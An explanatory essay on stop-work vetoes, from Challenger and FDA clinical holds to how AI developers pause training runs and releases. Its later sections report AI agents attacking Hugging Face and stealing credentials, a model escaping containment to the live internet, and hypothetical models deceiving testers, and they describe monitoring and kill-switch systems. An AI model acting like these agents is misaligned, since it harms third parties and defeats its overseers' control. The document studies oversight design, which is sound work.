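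In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety consulting firm that sells training in how to speak up, asked more than 2,600 workers in several industries what they did when they saw something unsafe. They said they stepped in about 39% of the time, though the true figure may be lower because people tend to remember their own conduct generously. A common reason for keeping quiet was that they expected the other person to become defensive or angry.

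This is thin evidence for a right that so many employers advertise. Both surveys are more than 15 years old, and neither measured how often workers formally stopped a job. An ideal study would compare how often someone saw a reason to stop work with how often work was stopped, but only the stops leave a record. The offshore rule requires companies to keep records of stop-work training and safety meetings, and to write down each decision to resume work, but its section on stop-work authority doesn't require them to report the number of stops to the regulator. BSEE's *2025 Regulatory Agenda Table* (2025) listed a further update of the safety management rules, which could be a chance to add that requirement. A low number would still be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the rig was safe or that the crew was afraid to stop work.

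### The night before Challenger

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon failed to see the danger they were in, whereas engineers saw the danger to the space shuttle Challenger before its last flight, described it to the right company managers and were overruled.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose sections met at joints sealed with rubber O-rings. A seal failure could destroy the vehicle. Cold makes the rubber harder and slower to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared using cold O-rings to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On 27 January 1986, the day before the launch, forecasters expected the temperature at the Florida site to fall to about 22°F overnight and be about 26°F at the planned launch time. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F. On that flight, hot gas had got past the main seals in two joints and blackened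 the grease behind them.

That evening Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended in a teleconference that NASA not launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, disputed the reasoning. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature could not be the whole explanation. George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about 30 minutes.

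During the break Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching.

Lund explained the reversal to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident. Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not. NRC staff faced much the same reversal over Davis-Besse in 2001.

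An exchange between Boisjoly and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, shows why the engineers had little chance of meeting this standard. Feynman noted that five of the seals did not fail on the flight. If Boisjoly had "proved" that cold seals would fail, the proof would have been wrong about most of them. Boisjoly had instead argued that the seals would be colder than anyone had tested, which was true and a good reason to wait.

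The managers had some evidence for their decision. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the risk, and Mason cited tests in which O-rings had sealed even with large pieces cut out. Boisjoly also accepted that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide against it. But a readiness review is supposed to establish that a vehicle is safe to fly, so missing data should have counted against the launch.

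Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final launch decision did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching or that its engineers still opposed it. The Commission concluded that they were "highly unlikely" to have launched if they had known all the facts. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Marshall, confirmed that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

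The same investigation described an earlier veto that had failed. After a seal problem in 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on the booster joint, which should have stopped flights until someone dealt with the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, was responsible for keeping the boosters flying, but he also had the power to waive the constraint. He had imposed it himself, then waived it for six flights in a row, and the senior officials above Marshall didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

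*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, reports that the Commission mainly blamed poor communication and management at the center, and notes how strongly that interpretation has shaped later discussion. Better communication would probably have prevented this launch, but the engineers would still have had no power to stop the launch if senior officials had heard them out and decided to fly anyway.

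### Columbia and the technical authorities

NASA's engineers again had to prove a danger they could not measure when foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch on 16 January 2003. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The engineers needed the images to find out how bad the damage was, but managers wanted evidence of serious damage before requesting any. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an angry email about the refusal but never sent it because he did not want to bypass his superiors. Columbia broke up on 1 February, killing its seven crew members.

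The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in August 2003 that NASA's safety staff depended too heavily on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. It recommended an independent technical authority to set the technical requirements, grant all waivers from them, decide what counts as an anomaly and independently verify launch readiness. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. The board also recommended that NASA headquarters fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule.

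NASA first gave the power to individual engineers, known as warrant holders, under its chief engineer. In 2006 it adopted its current system, which has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. Many of them work at the same NASA centers as the projects they oversee, but those projects don't fund them. The programme manager still makes most decisions, but needs the technical authorities' formal agreement to accept a remaining safety risk. If the risk is to people, those people or their representatives must also consent.

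Under NASA's rules, anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts together where they can and present their positions to the next level of management and the corresponding technical authority. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it goes up another level, as far as NASA's Administrator if necessary. A manager in Reinartz's position can still disagree with a dissent but isn't supposed to be able to keep it from the next level.

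The system had an early test in June 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both declined to approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might come off parts of its fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely that July. Griffin had overruled them openly, knowing their objections and giving his reasons, which was very different from what happened in 1986.

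### Starliner's empty return

Boeing's Starliner carried astronauts for the first time in June 2024. NASA and Boeing knew before launch that it had a small helium leak, which they judged acceptable. More leaks appeared in flight, and five thrusters stopped working as the spacecraft approached the space station, though the crew got four of them working again. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, should return to Earth in Starliner.

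Boeing believed that the astronauts could return safely on Starliner. NASA's engineers could not fully explain the thruster failures or predict whether they would happen again, and on 24 August the agency decided to bring the spacecraft back empty. It cited uncertainty and a "lack of expert concurrence", and did not require proof that the thrusters would fail. Starliner landed safely in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March.

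The safe landing doesn't show that NASA was too cautious, just as a safe flight would not have shown that launching Challenger was wise. But NASA's decision was better than the process that led to it. An investigation NASA published in February 2026 classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category, and found failures of leadership and culture as well as of hardware. Disagreements about how to bring the crew home had descended into unprofessional conduct. Dissent reached NASA's senior leaders in 2024, but raising it was a bad experience for some of the people involved, and they may be less willing to do it again.

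### From a paper right to a working one

A ban on reprisals works best against visible punishments. A worker can show that they were fired after stopping a job, but it is much harder to prove that they would otherwise have been promoted. After Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified about the teleconference, the company moved him to a lesser job, then restored him after members of Congress protested. Most people who stop a job can't expect that kind of help, so it matters more whether their managers treat mistaken stops as a normal part of the work when deciding on pay and promotion.

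The employer may also be afraid. A case study from the Online Ethics Center suggests that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves because they feared NASA would find a second supplier for the boosters. Protecting Boisjoly's job would not have removed that fear. At Hanford, on the day the unions stopped work, the contractor's president publicly endorsed their right to do so, which made it harder for any supervisor there to punish them.

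A separate reporting line helps when the objection is to a manager's own decision. A rig worker who sees a frayed cable can usually report it to a supervisor, who doesn't want the cable to break either. Thiokol's engineers objected to what their managers wanted to do, and the only official route upward went through those managers and Reinartz. NASA's technical authorities provide another route, although it leads to people who still answer to the Administrator.

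Somebody also has to be able to restart the work, or workers will hesitate to stop it and managers will look for ways around the rule. Naming one person makes the decision quick and makes it clear who is responsible. In the offshore version, however, this person may also be under pressure to finish the well. Hanford's 2010 procedure removed that weakness by giving the union a veto over the restart, at the risk of long disputes. For most work, the best arrangement is probably a named manager who needs written agreement from safety staff outside the project to restart.

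Workers may also be more likely to use stop-work authority in a crisis if they have already used it for small problems. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, but it is plausible, since stopping a job for the first time is much harder when millions of dollars depend on it. Hanford's procedure encouraged small stops by letting workers halt a job just to clarify an instruction. Berkeley Lab separates a formal stop from a "pause", in which two colleagues can settle a doubt and carry on without involving managers or safety staff. The offshore rule covers only imminent danger. A worker on the Deepwater Horizon who was merely puzzled by the drill-pipe pressure would have had a good reason to stop under Hanford's procedure, but a doubtful one under the current offshore rule.

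## How a veto changes the chance of error

Hanford's workers could stop a job over an unclear instruction, and many stops of that kind turn out to be unnecessary. Anyone with a veto can err by letting a dangerous step go ahead (a miss) or by stopping a safe one (a false alarm). An overseer could avoid every false alarm by never stopping anything, or every miss by stopping everything, so a sensible policy has to accept some of each.

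### When a stop is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a step will end in disaster if it goes ahead, L the loss from that disaster, and C the cost of stopping. Going ahead costs p × L on average. Stopping costs C, whether or not there was any danger. If stopping reliably prevents the loss, it is the cheaper choice when:

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L

Meteorologists have used this rule since the 1950s to decide when precautions against bad weather are worth taking.

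The same calculation applies to pausing a training run for a week. If the run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2.50 an hour each, 168 idle hours cost $42 million. If the possible loss is $1 billion, which is also a trigger in a draft bill in Congress, the threshold is 42 / 1,000, or 4.2%. These figures are illustrative, since chip prices vary and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that a particular run will cause a disaster.

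With a threshold this low, most justified stops will look like mistakes afterwards. If an overseer pauses every run that has a 5% chance of disaster, 19 out of 20 of those runs would have been fine. A reviewer can therefore be right to stop even when they expect no accident, so the question before the second vote on Davis-Besse was the wrong one. For a loss of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.042%, or about 1 in 2,400, and no existing test could show whether a run's risk is above or below that.

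The rule can still be used when experts disagree. Suppose half of them put the chance of disaster at 1% and half put it at 10%, and the overseer has no reason to trust one group more. The average is 5.5%, which is enough to justify the pause.

### What the simple rule leaves out

A pause may not prevent the disaster. If a week of extra testing has a one in four chance of finding and fixing the fault, it avoids only a quarter of the expected loss, and the threshold rises to 16.8%.

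The cost of the chips is also a poor estimate of the cost of the pause. The developer might use the chips for other work, which would make pausing cheaper, but it would also lose lead time. If a rival releases first and takes $200 million in sales, the pause costs $242 million and the developer's threshold becomes 24.2%.

Ten one-week pauses cost $420 million. If all ten are over the same suspected fault, they can avoid only one $1 billion loss, so the fault must be at least 42% likely to cause a disaster for the whole series to be worthwhile. An overseer who applies the 4.2% threshold each week could approve every pause without noticing the higher threshold for the series.

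People may also stop obeying. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, added a compliance rate, q, to the weather version of the rule. It is the probability that people act on a warning, so the average cost after a warning is:

q × C + (1 − q) × p × L

Compared with giving no warning, this saves q × (p × L − C). If q never changes, the threshold stays at C / L, but each warning is worth less than one that is certain to be obeyed. With a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss, a pause that the developer is certain to obey saves $58 million on average, and a recommendation that it follows half the time saves $29 million. If false alarms make people less likely to obey the next warning, each one does harm beyond the cost of the idle chips, and the overseer should wait for somewhat stronger evidence. This is less of a problem for a binding halt order than for advice, although Congress may take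 away a regulator's power if it often stops safe work.

### Reviewers in series and in parallel

The stopping rule applies to a single decision-maker, but a veto adds another. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how such arrangements affect error. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy, one reviewer's approval is enough, even if another reviewer has rejected the project.

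Suppose a developer's own review passes 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and a board passes 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. If both must approve and their mistakes are unrelated, the rates multiply, so 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of safe models pass and 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of dangerous ones do. The board stops four-fifths of the dangerous models that the developer would pass, but it also stops another 9 in every 100 safe models.

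If the board were replaced by a rival developer that had the same rates and could release the same kind of model, both companies would have to reject a model to keep it off the market. They would both reject only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of safe models, so 99% would reach the market. They would both reject 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of dangerous models, so 44% would reach the market, more than either company would release alone.

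| Arrangement | Safe models released | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | 90% | 30% |
| Developer and board must both approve | 81% | 6% |
| Either of two developers can release | 99% | 44% |

Whether the board is worth having depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose 100 models in every 1,000 are dangerous. The developer alone would release 810 safe models and 30 dangerous ones, and the board would stop 81 of the safe models and 24 of the dangerous ones. The board is then worth having if a disaster is at least 3.4 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe model. If only 10 models in 1,000 are dangerous, a disaster has to be at least about 37 times as bad. In the training-run example, the loss was about 24 times the loss from a pause, so the board would be worth having in the first case but not in the second.

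A board with several members can reduce both kinds of error. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their analysis to groups that decide together. If three people each pass 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and a majority decides, the group passes 97.2% of safe models and 10.4% of dangerous ones, which is better than any one member on both counts. If all three had to agree, the group would pass only 0.8% of dangerous models, but also only 72.9% of safe ones. Committees have drawbacks too, including the hours their members spend on each decision.

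### When reviewers share the same evidence

All these calculations assume that reviewers make unrelated mistakes. A board that relies on the developer's tests will tend to miss what the developer missed. If it passes 70% of the dangerous models that the developer has already passed, 21% get through (0.3 × 0.7) instead of 6%.

This board passes at least 21% of all dangerous models, only slightly more than the earlier board's 20%. If a board passed 21% but its mistakes were unrelated to those of the developer's staff, only 6.3% would get through both reviews, so nearly all the increase in dangerous models getting through comes from the overlap in mistakes. A board's overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of its value as a second check. A better measure is how often it catches dangers that the developer's staff have missed.

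Using AI models to review other AI models could create the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or a basic design. The measure ignores questions that both models got right, so shared correct answers don't make accurate models look more alike. It may still overstate the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

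*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reported that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The researchers worried that as models' faults became harder to find, people would rely more on AI reviewers, which were becoming more likely to share those faults. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so it is uncertain how much the mistakes of current models overlap. A board that uses AI reviewers would still be wise to choose some from outside the company it oversees.

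### What happens when the FDA stops a drug trial

Drug regulation offers better evidence on how often an overseer uses a veto and what happens next. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, but the company can start testing it on people without explicit approval. The company files an investigational new drug application, waits 30 days, and may begin the trial if the agency has not objected, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026).

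The FDA can issue a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds, which include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. The last ground leaves the burden of proof with the company, because the FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

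A hold also reverses the default, because the trial can't proceed until the FDA gives its permission. The company must respond in writing to every problem the FDA has identified, and the agency reviews a complete response within 30 days. A trial already running can't recruit new patients, and existing patients normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The head of the review division usually makes the decision, so the commissioner doesn't have to approve each one.

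In fiscal year 2013 the FDA's drug center received 1,410 initial applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. The most common reasons concerned how the company made the drug and checked its quality, followed by the trial's design or conduct, and then animal safety tests. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

Holds have been more common at the FDA's biologics center, which reviews vaccines and gene therapies, but the rate has fallen. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reported that the center placed holds on 26% of applications in fiscal year 2021 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2024. An official attributed the fall to earlier meetings with companies, better staff training and new internal procedures for imposing holds. Current and former FDA officials also found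 that a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 reduced holds on gene therapies, according to Inside Health Policy.

The fall is good news if early meetings led companies to fix their trials before applying, but it could mean more misses if the new procedures only made reviewers more reluctant to impose holds. The percentages alone don't show which explanation is right, and the officials who gave the favourable one were describing their own agency's work.

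Between 2020 and 2022, companies announced 33 FDA holds on gene and cell therapies. The FDA had formally lifted about 80% of them by the end of the study period, after an average of 6.2 months. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another harmful event, and the most common remedy was a change to the trial's plan. These are only the holds that became public, so they may not be typical.

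A hold that the FDA later lifts is not necessarily a false alarm, because it may have prevented an injury if the company changed the dose before getting permission to continue. The figures also don't include misses, and counting those would require someone to trace harm in trials that the FDA allowed. The evidence shows that a veto can be routine, affect a small minority of applications and usually end in permission, but it doesn't show how often the FDA was right.

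### The cost of a veto that nobody uses

A veto also affects companies that never receive a hold. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, funded the meeting behind the Reagan-Udall Foundation's report, so its participants had reasons to stress the drawbacks of holds. They described companies sending the FDA far more data than the rules required because they feared a hold, and reviewers asking for more than they needed. Each side's caution encouraged the other's. When the FDA said nothing, some trial sites still refused to start without a written statement that it was safe to proceed.

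Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained that reviewers often raised questions on about the 29th day. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reported his complaint and mentioned a suspicion that the agency did this to buy time. A short deadline that favours the applicant makes this problem predictable. A reviewer who hasn't finished by day 30 must either let the trial start or impose a hold, and a cautious one will impose the hold. The timetable would cause the resulting false alarm, so more staff might do more to prevent it than a change in the FDA's attitude to risk.

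The drug center imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, the most in 12 years and up from 198 in 2012. Of these, 259 stopped all the trials under an application and 121 stopped only some. Partial holds make stopping less disruptive because the FDA can block one risky trial and let the others continue. This lowers C in the stopping rule, so the agency can justify acting on weaker evidence. An AI overseer could similarly block one use of a model instead of its whole release.

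Companies can also take their trials elsewhere. In Australia, a company can notify the national regulator of a trial without having it assess the data, because ethics committees review the science. The number of early cancer trials starting there rose from 18 in 2012 to 75 in 2022. Participants at the industry meeting attributed the increase partly to the lighter procedure, though Australia's ethics committees and patient recruitment are also more centralised. The FDA has proposed its own optional notification route for some early trials.

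### Can a board replace competing developers?

A government that merged the leading AI developers into one project would lose whatever checks they provide on each other, and might appoint a safety board to replace those checks. The board would be better than competitors at stopping releases but would struggle to replace some of the information they produce.

Rival developers have the skill to find faults in each other's models and a commercial reason to publicise them. Having rivals also helps engineers diagnose faults. If two companies train similar models and only one deceives its testers, engineers know the fault is avoidable and can look for what differs between the two. The NRC could compare Davis-Besse with similar reactors, but a single AI project would have fewer examples to learn from.

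But no competitor can stop another's release. In the calculation above, two independent developers released 44% of dangerous models, while one developer and a board released 6%, or 21% if they shared evidence. Even a rather weak board does better than competition on this measure. If the two developers tended to miss the same dangers, they would release fewer dangerous models, but no fewer than the 30% that the less careful one would release alone.

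Competition also makes each developer less willing to pause. In the earlier example, a week's pause cost the developer $242 million, including sales lost to a rival. Suppose the developer also expects to pay only $100 million of a $1 billion disaster, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Pausing would then make financial sense only if the chance of disaster exceeded 242 / 100, or 242%, so the developer would never pause on financial grounds, however dangerous the run. The pause costs society much less, because the rival's gain offsets much of the developer's loss. A merged project would not face this pressure at home, but it would face it if its government believed it was in a race with another country.

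The case for the board is weakest if the same official chooses its members and the project's leaders. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, argued that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralised. A very capable person at the top makes good appointments throughout the system, and an incapable one can presumably make bad appointments just as widely. An official who picks a reckless project director may well pick a board that sees nothing wrong. With several developers, one bad appointment does not affect every reviewer, although their staff may still share training and assumptions.

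The FDA combines a veto with competition among drug companies. Its drug center received 1,960 new applications in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*, so its reviewers can compare one company's evidence with what they have seen from many others. An AI board with a veto over several developers could have a smaller version of this advantage. Suppose the two developers in the example each needed approval from an independent board that passed 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. About 89% of safe models and 9% of dangerous ones would be released. Those shares are 8 and 3 percentage points higher, respectively, than with a single developer under the same board.

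A government that insists on a single project could recover some of the comparisons it would lose by keeping two teams that build and test models separately. Giving the board its own testers would also help, because the board would not depend on evidence from the people whose work it was judging. Neither step would help much if a developer could release the same model from a country where the board had no authority. National regulators would then form a polyarchy, in which any one of them could allow a dangerous model to be released.

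## How AI developers stop a training run or a release

At the leading AI companies, most of the people who can stop a model work for the company that built it. OpenAI showed in 2026 that a developer can halt its own models, sometimes at great expense, but it is less clear who inside a company can insist on a halt when its executives want to continue.

### What a stop involves

A training run is easier to pause than a reactor. During training, the computers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to resume from that point. Engineers who stop the run lose only the work done since the last checkpoint, and they can restart from that checkpoint a week later.

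A checkpoint preserves everything the model has learned, including unwanted behavior. If a model has started deceiving its testers, resuming from the latest checkpoint restores the deception, and engineers may not know which earlier checkpoint is free of it. Going back a long way means repeating weeks of expensive computation, so a developer has a reason to try correcting the latest version instead.

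A developer ends internal deployment by withdrawing access from its staff and their AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and then used the failures to build new tests. A developer ends a public service by refusing requests for the model, and can offer customers an older one.

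Stopping a model can't undo what it has already done. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents stole the company's internal credentials and copied several of its private code repositories. Switching off the agents did not recover those copies. A program that an agent has started on someone else's computer can also keep running after the agent stops.

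### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI's system for stopping its research models halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a problem, it alerts staff or, when the risk is serious enough, pauses the job by sending the job's ID to Control Room.
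3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay occurs because the software keeps a temporary copy of its permissions, which can be slightly out of date. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again, so the default is the same as under a license. The system covers all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking a model down.

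Cutting off a model's output works well for stopping reinforcement learning, because a model that can't make new attempts at a task has nothing to learn from. In pretraining, the earlier stage, a model learns to predict existing text and takes no actions, so engineers have to stop the computation itself, though they usually have less reason to hurry.

Thirty-five seconds is short compared with the time it can take to notice a problem. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for the weekend attack on Hugging Face. Its agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in that attack. If spread evenly over 48 hours, that would be three or four actions every 35 seconds.

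OpenAI has since set time limits for raising alerts and pausing activity in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

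This rule gives staff something close to stop-work authority, and it puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. An engineer in Boisjoly's position would have to show only that nobody had shown the alert to be false, not that the model was dangerous. Applying the rule also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much as the model activity it covered.

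### The pauses of July to October 2026

OpenAI had a chance to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain recounts that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company has acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on these tests. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, OpenAI could have ordered a stop at any time, but no rule required it to decide whether the warning signs justified stopping.

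It has since stopped work on several occasions.

| When | What prompted the stop | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, straight after the Hugging Face incident | Its models had broken into another company's systems | Frontier model output in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | A check that each job could resume safely |
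| Announced on 18 August | The same incident, and early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run stayed on hold | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and more evidence that the models behaved as intended |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the live internet during training | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Proof that it had closed the gap, and further attempts to break the system |

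The August pause came closest to using a threshold fixed in advance. Once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had, making Astra the first model OpenAI had placed there. OpenAI believed that, with suitable tools and no human direction, Astra could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cited Axios' view that the pause was possibly the first time a leading developer had slowed one of its own models over such a risk.

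The framework contained no detailed safeguards for Critical models, so the threshold did not determine what OpenAI should do next. OpenAI had intended to add these safeguards before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising its protections for Astra and had restarted its largest run by the end of August. OpenAI had acknowledged part of the problem on 18 August, when it wrote that it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework.

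A failed assumption triggered OpenAI's pause in September. The company had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that a run is safe enough to continue. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the argument assumed the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions. When a developer writes down why it believes a run is safe, it also gets a list of reasons to stop, which is easier to apply than a general sense of danger.

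OpenAI stopped the affected run first and later extended the pause to its other top models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the wider pause on 26 September. The pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching government websites over the summer. In its own report, OpenAI attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September, although the timing made the disclosure look like the cause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) added in its headline that a kill switch had failed, which may help explain why OpenAI built Control Room to stop output when the system itself goes down.

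OpenAI ended the pause on 1 October, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI had named conditions for restarting, which was an improvement on the Peach Bottom shutdown, for which the NRC had no such criteria. But OpenAI also judged whether it had met those conditions, so it decided how long the pause lasted.

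OpenAI did not say in its August announcement which person or committee had ordered the pause. The pause would show that a safety committee could overrule executives only if the committee had imposed it. If executives chose to pause, they made a business decision that they can reverse. Executives also face pressure from competitors. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

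### A committee that can halt a release

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit parent has the clearest power to overrule executives. Months before the company restructured, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. At that time, this power came from OpenAI's own rules.

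In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI needed their agreement, which they gave after securing about 20 commitments. One kept OpenAI's safety committee under the nonprofit and confirmed the committee's power to halt releases. Another requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues.

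The Delaware Department of Justice also required that the committee's chair not sit on the company's board, but have the right to attend all board meetings and receive the information directors regularly get. This gives the chair, Zico Kolter, better access to the board than Thiokol's engineers had to NASA's senior officials. Shareholders can remove some of the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove Kolter this way because he isn't a director.

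In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had "sort of formally requested" delays twice, and that its questions before a final review had caused other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

This is good evidence that the committee can affect a release date, but executives accepted the request, so it doesn't show what would happen if they refused. The informal delays may matter more. A committee that can withhold approval only has to ask a good question to give the developer a reason to find the answer quickly.

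Not For Private Gain argued in September 2026 that the committee may still be too weak to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. The two boards also still overlapped almost completely. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October to name a second director who served only the nonprofit, and it had not yet done so. It had instead added two directors to both boards, both of whom ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers.

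The critics did not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack, which is a proper role but begins only after the attack has happened. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. He may have meant only that the corporation does the technical work, since a board committee cannot run the tests, but his testimony is less reassuring if he was also describing who checks that work.

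Directors who can halt a release may also face financial pressure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The directors therefore represent an organisation that gains if the company grows quickly.

### Does the power reach training?

The public wording gives the committee authority to oversee safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Development includes training, so the committee can clearly ask questions about a run, demand documents and criticise what it finds.

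The committee's power to stop a training run is less certain. The committee may require "mitigation measures", but the only halt mentioned in the wording is halting the release of models or AI systems. One could argue that pausing training is also a mitigation measure, and a milder one than blocking a finished product. A company that wanted to resist could reply that the power goes no further than halting a release, and that a training run isn't a release. Internal deployment is even harder to call a "release", because the model never leaves the company.

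Other parts of the agreements suggest a broader power. Not For Private Gain reported that California's agreement gives the committee approval rights over the company's safety and security decisions, and that the committee's powers must match its practice before the restructuring. That practice is apparently set out in a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The agreements probably let the committee require a pause in training, since oversight of development would mean little if the committee could only observe. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the document.

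### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's rules for stopping are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. In early versions, Anthropic promised to pause a model's training or deployment if the model's abilities called for stronger safeguards than the company had ready, and to wait until it had them. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough, though they had to inform the board of directors.

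In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. Time reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

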